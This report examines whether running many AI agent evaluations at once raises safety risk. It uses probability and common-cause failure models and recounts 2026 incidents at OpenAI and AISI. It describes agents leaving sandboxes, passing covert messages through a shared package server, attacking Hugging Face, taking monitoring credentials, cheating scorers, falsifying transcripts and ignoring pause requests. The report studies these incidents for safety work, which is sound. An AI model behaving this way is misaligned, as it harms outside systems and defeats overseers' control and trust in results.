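# Does Running Many AI Agent Evaluations in Parallel Increase Safety Risk?

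## How agent evaluations are run, and why so many run at once

An agent evaluation is a test in which an AI model uses software tools over many steps to complete a task, and a scorer then marks the result. The task might be to fix a bug in a program, handle an airline customer's request or, in tests of dangerous abilities, break into a computer set up as a target. AI companies use these tests to decide what protections a model needs before release. Government bodies and independent organisations such as the nonprofit METR also run them. One round of testing can take thousands of attempts, with hundreds running at once. In 2026, agents under test at OpenAI got out of their closed environments, which raised the question of whether running attempts in parallel adds a danger that running them one after another would not.

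A run is one agent's attempt at one task, from start to finish. Practitioners also call it a trial, a sample, an episode or a rollout. An evaluation's volume is its total number of runs, and its concurrency is the number under way at the same time.

### One run from start to finish

Every run begins with a task. *CUA-SPEEDRUN* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that operate a desktop computer, divides a task into a starting state, a plain-language instruction and a verifier that scores what the agent did. For a coding task, the starting state is a copy of a program with a known bug, the instruction describes the bug, and the verifier is a set of software tests that fail until the agent fixes the bug.

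Evaluation software then prepares a sandbox, the closed computing environment that the run should stay inside, and copies the task's files into it. One widely used package is Inspect, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most advanced models. AISI says METR and the safety lab Apollo Research both build their evaluations on Inspect.

The model runs on a server outside the sandbox, often at the company that made it, and produces only text. A program called the scaffold, or agent harness, turns that text into action. The scaffold sends the model the instruction and a list of tools. The model answers with a request, such as to run a certain command. The scaffold has the sandbox carry out the request and returns the output to the model, which then makes its next request. On desktop tasks, one turn of this loop, from action to fresh screenshot, typically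 takes two or three seconds, Aggarwal and colleagues write.

The loop stops when the agent submits its answer or hits a limit. AISI's *Running Evals* lists limits on time, messages, cost and tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). The choice of limit affects the result. AISI found that agents need more tokens for tasks that take human experts longer, so a token limit that suits short tasks stops agents before they finish long ones. One cyber task takes an expert about 20 hours, and no model AISI tested solved it with fewer than 30 million tokens, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*.

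A program, another AI model with a marking guide, or a person then scores the result. For coding tasks, the cleanest method is to copy the agent's changes out of its sandbox and test them in a fresh one. *Sandman* (2026), a sandbox service for training agents, uses this method. A good scorer ignores the agent's own account of its success. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent ends by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

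Each run leaves behind a transcript, the full record of messages, tool calls and results. In one case study, AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covered 6,390 transcripts, many of them equivalent to dozens of pages of text.

### What separate runs still share

Inspect gives every run its own sandbox, and its default configuration blocks network access from inside. AISI's *Sandboxing* explains that the scaffold, the tools' own code and the scorer run in the main evaluation process, outside the sandbox, and keep their network access, as does a web-search tool. A custom configuration replaces the default, and the container software then allows outbound internet traffic unless the evaluator switches it off.

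Shared infrastructure means any service, network, account or credential that more than one run can reach. Its most basic part is the host machine. Many sandboxes are containers, which use fewer resources than virtual machines because they share the host's operating-system core. With the common container software Docker, Inspect by default allows two sandboxes at once per host processor, so a 64-processor machine may run 128. AISI advises evaluators not to rely on ordinary user restrictions to contain an adversarial model, because a capable one may gain full control of its container.

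All runs of one model also send their requests to the same model provider. Coding and cyber tasks often need software packages, and an organisation that does not want its agents on the open internet will usually run an internal copy of the public package libraries. OpenAI described such a setup in an August 2026 technical report. Each run had its own container, but the containers fetched packages from one internal server, and many of them logged in to it with the same credential. When a task requires the web, every run with access can reach the same public sites and may be able to post something there that other runs can find.

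### Four kinds of parallelism

Runs pile up for different reasons, and the reason affects who their neighbours are.

The simplest case of parallel evaluation is repeating one task. A model's output varies, so an agent that succeeds once may fail the next time, and evaluators repeat the task to measure how often it succeeds. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which 50 runs of 30 seconds each take 25 minutes in sequence but 30 seconds with 50 workers. The agents running at the same time are all copies of the same agent, working on the same problem.

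An evaluator can also start many tasks from one benchmark at the same time. A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a common scoring method. *ExploitGym* (2026), which tests whether agents can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks, has 898 tasks. In robotics, *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes a benchmark of 1,000 simulated episodes. Its engineers ran 24 workers at once on eight graphics processors, compared with eight workers in a naive set-up, and could then finish a full evaluation within a day. Inspect runs the samples of a task in parallel by default.

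Evaluators can also run several benchmarks or several models at once. AISI's *Parallelism* highly recommends running multiple models concurrently, because each provider has its own connection limit and the models do not compete for connections.

Evaluations can also run alongside training, which is harder for evaluators to see. Developers train agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a task, a scorer turns the result into a reward, and the developer updates the model accordingly. These attempts need the same sandboxes and scorers as an evaluation, so it makes sense to build one platform for both. OpenAI's container service handled both training and evaluation. *InfiX-V1* (2026) reports a total of over 100,000 sandboxes used for training and evaluation over the life of one project. Shanghai AI Lab's *Safactory* (2025) also feeds the records of evaluation runs back into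 training. On such platforms, an evaluation can share services with training runs that no evaluator launched.

### Why evaluators want it

One obvious reason to run agent evaluations in parallel is to save time. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) carried out 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service, at a cost of about $40,000, or roughly $1.84 a run. They write that a single benchmark can take weeks in sequence, which is why public leaderboards often lack the newest models. Spreading the work over hundreds of virtual machines cut the time to hours. If each run took ten minutes, the whole set would take 151 days in sequence, but about 12 hours with 300 runs at a time. The model fees would barely change, since providers generally charge by the token.

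In July 2026 OpenAI started experiments on ExploitGym that launched tens of thousands of agents across several models, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). This figure counts launches, so fewer agents may have been active at once. But it covers only one benchmark, while Kapoor and colleagues' October 2025 work covered nine.

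Statistical precision also requires many runs. If an agent succeeds in a fraction *p* of *n* independent runs, the standard error of the measured rate is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Halving the error therefore takes four times as many runs. At a true success rate of 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points with 100 runs and 2.5 with 400. Detecting rare behaviour can take even more. If an agent does something dangerous once in a thousand runs on average, 100 runs have less than a 10% chance of showing it even once, and a 95% chance takes about 3,000. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) to balance statistical power against budget when choosing the number of test items and trials.

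Precise results require many runs, which could be done one by one over a year if release schedules allowed it. Developers test a model before launch, and outside evaluators work between receiving a near-final model and its release. The model's customers are in a hurry too. Anthropic observes that when a stronger model appears, teams without ready-made evaluations face weeks of testing, while their competitors can upgrade in days.

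Evaluation software limits concurrency for engineering reasons. Inspect caps the number of sandboxes, samples and connections so that machines stay stable and providers do not reject requests. The provider's rate limit is usually the tightest constraint, according to AISI's *Model Concurrency*, and the default ceiling is 100 simultaneous connections per model. When more samples run at once, Inspect writes finished ones to its log less often, so an interruption loses more of them. Kapoor and colleagues caution that their agent timings may be unrepresentative because massively parallel requests run into rate limits.

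### Why some tests switch safeguards off

A commercial model is normally trained to refuse some requests, and automated filters called classifiers block others. These protections interfere with tests of the most dangerous things the model could do. A score near zero might mean that the model cannot break into the target, or that a filter stopped it from trying. The difference matters because a user may find a way past the filter, and a thief who copies the model can run it without the filter.

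OpenAI ran ExploitGym without its production classifiers to estimate the model's maximum cyber ability and design safeguards to match. The international network's guide also says that evaluators may need to adjust prompts to reduce refusals if they want to measure the upper bound of a model's ability. (Agent evaluations are outside the guide's formal scope, but it says its practices apply to many of them.) METR (2026) received both a "railfree" version and the final version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for its pre-release test.

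When an evaluation disables cyber filters, containing the agent depends entirely on the sandbox and the people watching it. OpenAI concluded afterwards that its production guardrails would have detected the July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, as unsafe. Many agent evaluations, such as testing whether an agent can rebook a flight, don't require disabling these filters.

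### What counts as an incident

An incident occurs when an agent acts outside its permitted scope in a way that harms, or could harm, systems or people. An agent that leaves its sandbox without permission has caused an incident even if it does nothing further, but one that breaks into the target named in its task has not, even if the skill it shows is alarming. Kapoor and colleagues found agents that booked flights with the wrong credit card, which would be serious in a real airline's system but is only a poor result in a simulated one.

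The most obvious kind of harm is harm to outsiders, as in the Hugging Face break-in. Harm to the evaluator's own systems also counts, such as when heavy agent activity put OpenAI's internal package server out of service earlier that July.

False results can cause harm when someone later relies on them for a safety decision. Some come from agents breaking the rules. Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases in which agents located a benchmark's answers online. METR could not get a robust measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities on its software tasks because the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. The model's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. Other false results involve no misconduct, and so no incident, but can mislead a decision just as badly. Anthropic points out that when a memory shortage makes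 several runs fail together, those runs are no longer independent evidence about the agent. If the failures lower a dangerous-capability score, a developer may release the model with weaker safeguards than it needs.

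## Many runs compared with many runs at once

Tens of thousands of runs give agents tens of thousands of chances to do something they shouldn't, whether the runs take an afternoon or a year. An incident in a large parallel evaluation might therefore come from the number of runs, from running them at the same time, or both. The evaluator can address concurrency by spreading the same tests over a longer period, but addressing volume means running fewer tests.

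Doing fewer runs makes results less precise. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) found that a coding score based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run was picked. The comparison below keeps the number of planned runs fixed and changes only their schedule.

### The same thousand runs on three schedules

Suppose an evaluator plans 1,000 one-hour runs, each with a 1% chance of producing an incident. Running them one after another, around the clock, takes about 42 days. Running them in ten waves of 100 started together, with someone checking each wave before the next one starts, takes ten hours plus the time for checks. Running all 1,000 at once takes one hour.

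If each of *N* independent runs has probability *p* of an incident, all of them pass without one with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ, so the chance of at least one incident is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. With *p* = 1% and *N* = 1,000, that is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.996%. For an incident that happens in one run in 10,000, it is 9.5%. The formula does not depend on when the runs happen. If the evaluator completes every run, concurrency alone therefore adds no risk, and all three schedules have the same chance of an incident and the same expected number of incidents, *Np*, which is 10 at the 1% rate.

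*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) derives the same formula and states that it holds when the agents share nothing, nobody stops one agent because of what another did, and the runs are statistically independent. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that counts decisions instead of runs and lets *p* vary between them. Counting decisions makes sense for agents because a long run has more chances for something to go wrong than a short one. During the OpenAI incident, agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged messages through the internal package server. Bouke estimates from a chart in OpenAI's report that the share of agents taking part was about zero at the three lowest reasoning-effort settings and about 7% at the highest. A fair comparison of schedules therefore needs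 the same limits on every run.

The chance also varies widely between models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cyber test in July 2026, with internet access on and the developers' cyber filters off. In 10 of them, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Nine of these were among the 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5 (21%), and one was among the 35 runs of GPT-5.6 Sol (3%).

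Runs that never exchange information can still go wrong together, because they use the same model or the same broken task. In a number of AISI's runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within the rules. Bouke points out that when runs are dependent, the chance of at least one incident can be anywhere from *p* to *Np*, capped at 100%. For 50 runs at 1% each, the range is 1% to 50%, while the chance would be 39.5% if the runs were independent.

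*agent-risk* (2026) measured policy violations in 1,600 trials in which one agent worked on a task for up to seven steps and a second then continued in the same workspace. The first agent violated policy in 16.9% of trials and the second in 11.5%. Both did so in 8.5% of trials, compared with about 2% if their violations had been independent. Because the violations clustered, at least one occurred in about 20% of trials, rather than the 26% expected under independence. The agents worked in turn, so concurrency did not cause this dependence.

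### Stopping at the first incident

Sequential and parallel runs carry different risks if the evaluator is willing to stop after an incident. For example, the evaluator might recognise an incident immediately and start no more runs, but let those already under way finish.

If each run has a 1% chance of an incident and the evaluator does the runs one at a time, the first incident comes after about 100 runs on average, and the evaluator stops with one incident. In waves of 100, each wave produces 100 × 0.01 = 1 incident on average. The chance that a wave has no incidents is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 36.6%, so the chance that it triggers a stop is 63.4%. The evaluator therefore runs 1 ÷ 0.634 = 1.58 waves on average, with about 1.6 incidents. If all 1,000 runs start at once, there are no later runs to cancel, and the evaluator should expect 10 incidents.

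The rate is 1% per run on every schedule. The slower schedules have fewer incidents because the evaluator starts fewer runs, about 100 one at a time and 158 in waves. If the evaluator then resumes without changing anything and completes all 1,000, the expected total goes back to 10. The reduction lasts only if the evaluator fixes the cause or abandons the remaining runs. With a complete fix, the evaluator can get all 1,000 results on any schedule, with about 1 incident if the runs go one at a time, 1.6 in waves or 10 all at once.

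Stopping after an incident prevents even more incidents when they share a cause. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a flaw in the set-up makes every run go wrong, and that otherwise none does. The chance of at least one incident is 1% however the runs are scheduled. But the expected number of incidents is 0.01 if the runs go one at a time, 1 if they go in waves of 100 and 10 if all 1,000 go at once, because a single run is enough to expose the flaw and any later runs can be stopped. This is a good reason to follow the advice in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) to start in a sandbox with few agents and increase complexity as trust in the controls grows.

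AISI reported nine incidents in 43 runs of Mythos 5. At that rate, the first would come around the fifth run on average, so a cautious schedule might have revealed the problem about then. This estimate is rough because some later agents used accounts and instructions that an earlier one had left behind, and someone would also have had to notice the first incident.

Starting runs at different times does not help if nobody checks the earlier runs before starting more. OpenAI's agents set up their main message board on July 8, and METR found that many more agents joined it as OpenAI launched new sets on July 10 and 11.

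### When the alarm comes late

The detection delay is the time between the start of an incident and the moment someone recognises it and can act. In AISI's case, the unsanctioned behaviour began on July 25 and the alert came on July 28. The team then ended all runs within an hour. At OpenAI, agents began accessing the public internet on July 8, and the alert that led to the shutdown came on July 19.

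Runs that are active during the delay can cause incidents too. Suppose now that responders can halt every run the moment they recognise an incident. Suppose also that incidents are equally likely at any point in a run, and that a new run starts whenever one ends, until the 1,000 are used up. With *c* runs active, each lasting a time *T*, a delay of *D* adds about *cpD*/*T* incidents to the first one. For one-hour runs with *p* = 0.01, the expected totals are:

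| Runs active at once | No delay | 6 minutes | 30 minutes | 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 |

In this simple model, running evaluations simultaneously adds incidents only when recognition or shutdown is slow. If both were instant, even 1,000 simultaneous runs would produce only one incident. The earlier example had 10 incidents because active runs were allowed to finish.

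How much delay is acceptable depends on the length of the runs. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging concerning activity, and expects them to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes. That could take an hour in total, and by then 1,000 simultaneous one-hour runs would all be over. If each run lasted three days, the same hour would add only about 0.14 expected incidents. A delay of 11 days is too long for almost any schedule. Even one-hour runs done one at a time would reach about 3.6 expected incidents, and with 100 or 1,000 at a time, all 10 would have happened.

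These sums count every incident equally, but one that lasts for days may do more harm than several short ones. The 19 unsanctioned actions that AISI catalogued came mainly from one sustained line of activity by one agent.

### The argument that concurrency raises risk

So far, the runs have not affected one another, and the delay has not depended on how many are active. The argument against heavy concurrency drops both simplifications. It has four premises:

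1. Runs can reach something in common.
2. Agents use it to affect one another.
3. Overseers notice later, or judge worse, when more runs are active.
4. More runs are under way when the alarm comes.

If agents have shared access and use it to spread misbehaviour, *p* rises. Slower oversight lengthens *D*, and more active runs raise *c*. The expected number of further incidents is proportional to the product of all three, so doubling each would multiply it by eight.

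An evaluator can test whether runs in a given set-up can reach a shared resource. Wu and colleagues examined 14 deployments of public agent evaluations and tried to pass harmless markers between runs in some of them. With the default settings of mini-SWE-agent, a coding agent, three markers crossed from one container to another. With Harbor, a package that gives each project its own network, the attempt failed. If similar attempts failed for every network, account, writable service and scoring folder in an evaluation, that would refute the first premise for that evaluation, though the premise could still be true of others.

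Cross-run interference occurs when one run changes the conditions, behaviour or result of another. METR found strong evidence of it at OpenAI. Agents noticed parallel runs because the package server showed what other agents were fetching. About 1,200 agents used the message board, about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, and together agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone. But 14 of the 22 incidents since January 2025 that Bouke lists involved a single agent. Seven involved several agents, and one is unclear. In all seven, the agents improvised a channel that nobody had meant to provide. The list does not count uneventful evaluations, so it cannot show whether sharing makes incidents more frequent.

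Bouke proposes comparing isolated agents with agents that can share, giving both groups the same total budget of attempts. If the sharing group had no more incidents than the isolated one, that would count against the idea that agents make one another worse. The test would not separate the effect of sharing from the effect of running at the same time. To do that, an experimenter would need four groups, with sharing and isolated agents each run both at the same time and one after another. If sharing agents went wrong just as often when run one after another, sharing would be the cause, and spreading runs out would not fix the problem.

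Experiments give mixed evidence on whether running agents at the same time matters. In *agent-risk*, the second agent violated policy about equally often whether it took over from the first directly or started from a saved copy of the first agent's finished workspace, which suggests that the timing of the handover made little difference. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) reports a large effect of timing on coding success. With the correct tests available, open-weight models succeeded 96% of the time when one agent did the whole job and 32% when agents worked on it in parallel. Letting one agent finish before the next began recovered the lost performance. This shows that simultaneous work can matter once agents share files, although clashing edits are not misconduct.

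An evaluator could test the premise about overseers by staging incidents among 10, 100 and 1,000 active runs with the same staff, then measuring how many incidents people miss and how long they take to recognise the others, including any wait for a reviewer. If neither figure rose with the number of simultaneous runs, the premise would be wrong. The real delays were about three days at AISI and 11 days in OpenAI's much larger evaluation, but they don't settle the question because the two evaluations also differed in their models, networks and monitoring. AISI had no monitoring built to watch the evaluation live, and general security monitoring caught the unusual traffic.

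Unless the work is already over, higher concurrency necessarily means more runs are under way when the alarm is raised. Evidence could still refute the claim that this leads to more harm. For example, an evaluator could log incidents between the first one and the shutdown, and find that responders usually halt everything before a second occurs. OpenAI is developing tools to halt evaluations by type of workload, agent or task, which should make a halt that early more likely.

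### The case for running them together

If 1,000 one-hour runs are done one at a time, filters stay off and credentials stay active for six weeks. Starting all the runs at once shortens this to an hour. OpenAI observes that accidental security gaps often come from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks, and a one-hour test leaves little time for these. Targets can also expire during a longer test. Bouke lists an Anthropic incident in which the agent's target had expired after 24 hours, so the agent could not complete its task within the rules. However, the agents run for a total of 1,000 hours on either schedule, so if the sandbox has a hole from the start, they have just as long to find it.

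A short window is also easier to staff. Keeping one person on watch for 42 days takes about 1,000 hours of work, much of it at night and at weekends. With waves of 100, a team of 20 could watch five runs each for ten hours. That is 200 hours of work, and it could be scheduled for a day when everyone who can order a shutdown is available. This assumes that a person can watch five runs about as well as one.

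Simultaneous runs are easier to compare because they share the same network conditions and load on the model provider. Coordinated changes are also easier to notice. According to METR, more than 50 agents found OpenAI's message board within a few hours of its first message and sent over a thousand messages. Someone comparing live runs could have seen that burst, but the same messages spread over six weeks might have looked like stray errors.

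Concurrency can also reduce carryover, which is interference from something left behind by a run that has ended. *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* (Casheekar and Tangirala, 2026) demonstrated carryover by replaying fixed tool calls without an AI model. In each pair of runs, the first sent a shared service a request to change a value, and the second started with fresh task files but used the same service. In 150 of 200 pairs, the first run's change arrived late and altered the second run's score. This happened in every pair where the change took any time to apply. It never happened when each run had its own storage, or when the researchers waited for the change to finish and then reset and checked the service. The researchers added the delay deliberately, so the 75% rate doesn't measure how common the problem is.

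On July 19, agents in a separate OpenAI evaluation, running on a different model, found material that earlier agents had left in the package server's storage and used it to regain administrator access. Runs that all start together from a clean state have no leftovers from earlier runs to use, though they may still affect one another. Running evaluations in sequence lets the evaluator clean up between runs, so running them all at once is safer in this respect only if that cleanup is unreliable.

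Some agents have to run their tasks in sequence because they carry lessons from one task to the next. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) compares three methods of doing this with an agent that keeps nothing between tasks, so its runs can overlap. The agents that are easiest to test in parallel are therefore those whose runs depend on each other least, provided that the infrastructure also keeps the runs separate.

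Slow testing also carries risk, because a dangerous model goes unexamined for longer. The developer's staff may already be using it, and OpenAI now plans alignment evaluations for models that it uses only internally. In the example with a complete fix after the first stop, switching from 1,000 runs at once to waves of 100 avoids about 8.4 incidents and takes nine more hours, plus time for the checks. Running them one at a time avoids only another 0.6 incidents and takes about six weeks.

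## Shared infrastructure as a common point of failure

An evaluation with several safeguards can lose them all at once if they depend on the same machine. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The IAEA's *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992), a guide for analysts of nuclear plants, defines such events as "multiple failures of components from shared root causes". For example, three backup pumps provide little backup if they came from the same faulty batch or share one power cable. Most of the plant studies completed shortly before the guide appeared found that common-cause failures added significantly to the risk of reactor core damage.

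The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, considers it a key step to identify groups of components with a high potential to fail from the same cause, usually because they are alike in purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. The runs of an agent evaluation fit this description well because they use the same model and software and often attempt the same task.

### The beta-factor model

The beta-factor model is the simplest way to quantify shared failure. Let *Q* be the probability that a given component fails, and let β be the share of that probability that comes from causes common to the whole group. The common cause then occurs with probability β*Q*, and each component fails independently with probability (1 − β)*Q*. According to the software company PTC's manual page *Beta Factor Model*, the model assumes that every component in the group fails when the common cause occurs.

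Suppose an evaluation has one safeguard that keeps agents off the internet and another that stops them from communicating, and that each fails in 1% of evaluations. If the safeguards are independent, both fail with probability 0.01², or 1 in 10,000. Now let β be 0.1, which the IAEA offers as a presumably cautious value for a first screening of plant components. The probability that both fail is about

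β*Q* + [(1 − β)*Q*]² = 0.001 + 0.009² ≈ 0.00108,

or 1 in 925, nearly 11 times as high. A third safeguard of the same kind would bring the independent figure down to one in a million. With β at 0.1, it would only bring the probability down to about 1 in 1,000, because the common cause defeats the third safeguard along with the other two.

The same calculation applies to runs. If each of 1,000 runs has a 1% chance of an incident, the expected number of incidents is about 10 whatever the value of β. But when β is 0.1, an evaluation usually has about nine incidents, and one evaluation in a thousand has an incident in all 1,000 runs. An evaluator who prepares for only about 10 incidents will be badly unprepared if every run has one.

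The value of 0.1 comes from plant hardware, and nobody has measured β for agent evaluations. Unlike a pump, an agent might search for a weak point it shares with others and tell them about it. The IAEA's number is less useful here than its advice that analysts represent shared equipment explicitly where they can, instead of folding it into a general factor. For an evaluation, that means listing each service the runs can reach and working out which safeguards would still work if that service failed or an agent took control of it.

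The model also leaves out time, which matters for concurrency. An overloaded server disrupts only the runs that need it at that moment, but any run that finds a security hole can use it, even a month later. A file left on a server can also affect runs that start long after the agent that wrote it has stopped. All three problems occurred at OpenAI in 2026.

### One server behind thousands of sandboxes

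OpenAI's internal package server was partly a protection, since it kept agents away from the public package libraries. But the server needed internet access to fetch the packages, and it did not keep its users' activity separate. The safeguards separating agents from the internet and from each other therefore both depended on the same server.

According to OpenAI, the trouble began in training on May 8, when an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not open. It tried to reach the internet through the package server and failed, but left a file there. On May 12, an agent in a different training run needed a missing protein database file. It reasoned that another agent might have a copy and left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents began finding such notes the next day and added their own. The shared credential already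 allowed them to write to the server, so they did not have to break into anything.

By May 26, agents had found a way onto the internet through the server, partly by using information in the notes. On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym evaluation gained administrator control of the server. Late on July 4, sustained heavy traffic from agents took it down. Staff investigating the outage discovered the administrator-level break-in, but those leading the response did not yet understand the importance of the notes. They blocked the known route to administrator access, removed the shared credential from new runs and rebuilt the server, which also erased the notes. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7.

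The repair addressed one flaw and one credential, but agents in separate sandboxes still shared a server that could reach the internet. The agents soon found that they could create folders on the server and use the folder names as messages.

The rebuild also could not erase what the main model had already learned, and neither could cleaning the servers between runs. OpenAI had trained this model, a research prototype it did not intend to release, during the weeks when agents had the first message board and unintended internet access. OpenAI later reviewed the training records and found that agents had sometimes improvised channels to communicate and that training had reinforced the habit. This probably made the package server a more obvious place for agents to leave messages during the July evaluations.

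### The July evaluations

The restarted ExploitGym experiments gave agents budgets of different sizes, and METR found that many of the tens of thousands of runs lasted days. According to OpenAI's event log, agents first regained internet access just after midnight UTC on July 8, and the first message between agents came about 16 hours later. Late that evening, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for help, which started the main message board.

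By the end of July 13, the board's roughly 1,200 participants had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. If "tens of thousands" of runs means at least 20,000, these participants made up at most about 6% of them. The beta-factor model assumes that a common cause makes every component fail, so it would have overstated how many runs this failure affected. It also would not have represented how the failure grew as agents found the board and told others what they had discovered.

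Much of the activity rested on a mistaken belief about how the test was scored. ExploitGym hides a string of text on each target, and an agent proves it has broken in by returning the string. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to calculate the strings without attacking the targets. But they had read in the ExploitGym paper that a scorer would also check whether an agent had used the intended vulnerability, so they looked for ways to fool the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the calculated strings.

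The roughly 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face were mostly trying to learn how the scorer worked. METR analyzed 100 agents that joined around the busiest hour and found that 97 showed an interest in the scorer, and that this was the main motive for about 60. Between July 10 and 13, agents exploited flaws in Hugging Face's software and used credentials that its users had exposed online to take control of parts of its production systems and copy private data. Some agents also falsified parts of their own transcripts, and METR found small-scale examples in about 7% of the transcripts it examined.

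Many of the runs stopped together at about 01:30 on July 12. METR does not know why, but suspects that an outside process ended them, because two large batches that started at different times stopped at the same moment. All 11 agents that METR ranked as the attack's main coordinators had stopped by early that day, and activity on the board fell sharply. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on July 13. An ordinary common-cause failure may therefore have slowed the attack more than any safeguard designed to stop it.

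The package server remained in use. On July 19, agents in a separate evaluation used leftover material to regain administrator access, as described earlier. From there they gained control of a research cluster that supported OpenAI's sandboxes and obtained stored credentials, including some for the company's security monitoring tool. This activity and the attack on Hugging Face involved the same server, but OpenAI says the activity against its own systems did not contribute to that attack.

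### Impossible tasks and long budgets

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that a model had solved.

METR cites a higher estimate of faulty tasks from ExploitGym's creators, who say about 30% to 40% are impossible to solve with the intended vulnerability. OpenAI instead counted the tasks without a correct answer. Its scorer accepted the hidden string however an agent obtained it, so some tasks that can't be solved as intended may still have counted as solved.

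An agent with an impossible task runs out of legitimate things to try. In ExploitGym, agents often then thought of downloading another version of the target software or looking up instructions for attacking it, and the package server was the obvious place to start. Agents given the spreadsheet and protein tasks in May had turned to the same server for much the same reason. An impossible task is thus a separate common cause, because every agent that receives it runs out of legitimate options, whether the runs take place together or months apart.

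OpenAI allowed some runs far more reasoning than its public products offer, which gave agents more time to explore. Participation in the message board rose with reasoning effort. OpenAI reports that agents rarely gave up on a task and often turned to less acceptable methods as time went on.

This pattern seems to reflect persistence, but long budgets also increase the number of runs active at once. If 1,000 runs start each day, about 42 are active at any moment when each lasts an hour, and about 3,000 when each lasts three days. A longer run has more time both to probe its surroundings alone and to meet other agents, and OpenAI's chart of participation by reasoning effort cannot separate these two effects.

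### Which parts needed runs to overlap

The July 4 outage is the part of the incident most clearly linked to concurrency, because a server that fails under heavy traffic could probably have handled the same requests spread over a longer period. For the rest of the incident, the best evidence of such a link is what agents did for one another.

Because tasks were repeated, many agents had exactly the same task as another agent. Some teamed up with their duplicates to solve the task or cheat on it. About ten hours after the main board began, an agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger remaining budget. It asked the founder for its notes and received them, then organised work for hundreds of agents. METR estimates that this agent sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received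 work that traced back to it.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents pooling work and computing power across separate evaluations. This pooling undermines a basic control, the fixed budget for each run. Evaluators expect that budget to cap the effort that goes into any one problem, but once agents can hand over unfinished work, several of them can use their budgets on the same problem.

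Agents also gave up their own chances of success to inform others. One announced that it would try to force its container to reset, which might end its run. It never reported back, and its transcript stops soon after the experiment. Other agents waited, concluded that the damage was permanent and warned everyone not to repeat the test. A lone agent trying the same thing would have lost its run and gained nothing. Some agents arranged for details about the scorer to reach the board after they had submitted their answers and shut down, when only other runs could use the information.

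Many of these exchanges could have happened even if the agents' runs had not overlapped. The founder's notes could have waited on the server for a successor, just as the material from July 13 waited until July 19. A warning about a failed experiment is as useful to an agent that starts a week later. But agents running in sequence could not have answered one another's questions, divided up work as it came in, or asked others to hold off while they finished a step. About 27% of the non-file messages that METR could classify were questions or requests. Later agents might have read some of these, as happened with the first notes in May, but an agent near the end of its budget needed an answer while it was still running.

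Working at the same time also made the agents faster. They went from running code on a single Hugging Face server to administrator access across several clusters in under 13 hours, with different agents working on different parts. If each had started only after the last one finished, Hugging Face would probably have had much longer to notice and close the gaps. But the agents also overwrote one another's work and ignored requests to pause, and by July 13 they had not found a general way to cheat the scorer. METR could not tell how much of the coordination helped them and how much distracted them.

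The order of events is evidence against concurrency as the main cause. Agents reached the internet on July 8, about 16 hours before the first message in OpenAI's log. On July 9 one agent broke out of its sandbox into the surrounding virtual machine, and a second did so independently that night. Network controls blocked the second agent's attempt to reach the internet, but it then got through using the package server. Single agents also found the first usable Hugging Face credentials and the first way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers, although the agent that found the credentials was probably following up a request from the board. An evaluator running one agent at a time could have had a serious incident with this model and this server.

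The model mattered too. OpenAI had trained it for persistence and for collaboration with other agents. METR attributes about 95% of the agents in the attack to this research model and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol. This share alone does not prove that the research model was more prone to join, since OpenAI may have run it more often. A test that OpenAI built after the incident gives better evidence that the conditions of a run affect behaviour. In preliminary experiments, the tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100 when models used the instructions and software that accompany OpenAI's public products, a change unrelated to scheduling.

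The main events depended on overlap to different degrees:

| Event | Could one agent have done it alone? | Did runs have to overlap? |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange of notes, from May | No, someone had to read them | No, a later run could |
| Server outage, July 4 | Unlikely | Yes, if load was the cause |
| Internet access, July 8 | Yes | No |
| Sandbox exits, July 9 | Yes | No |
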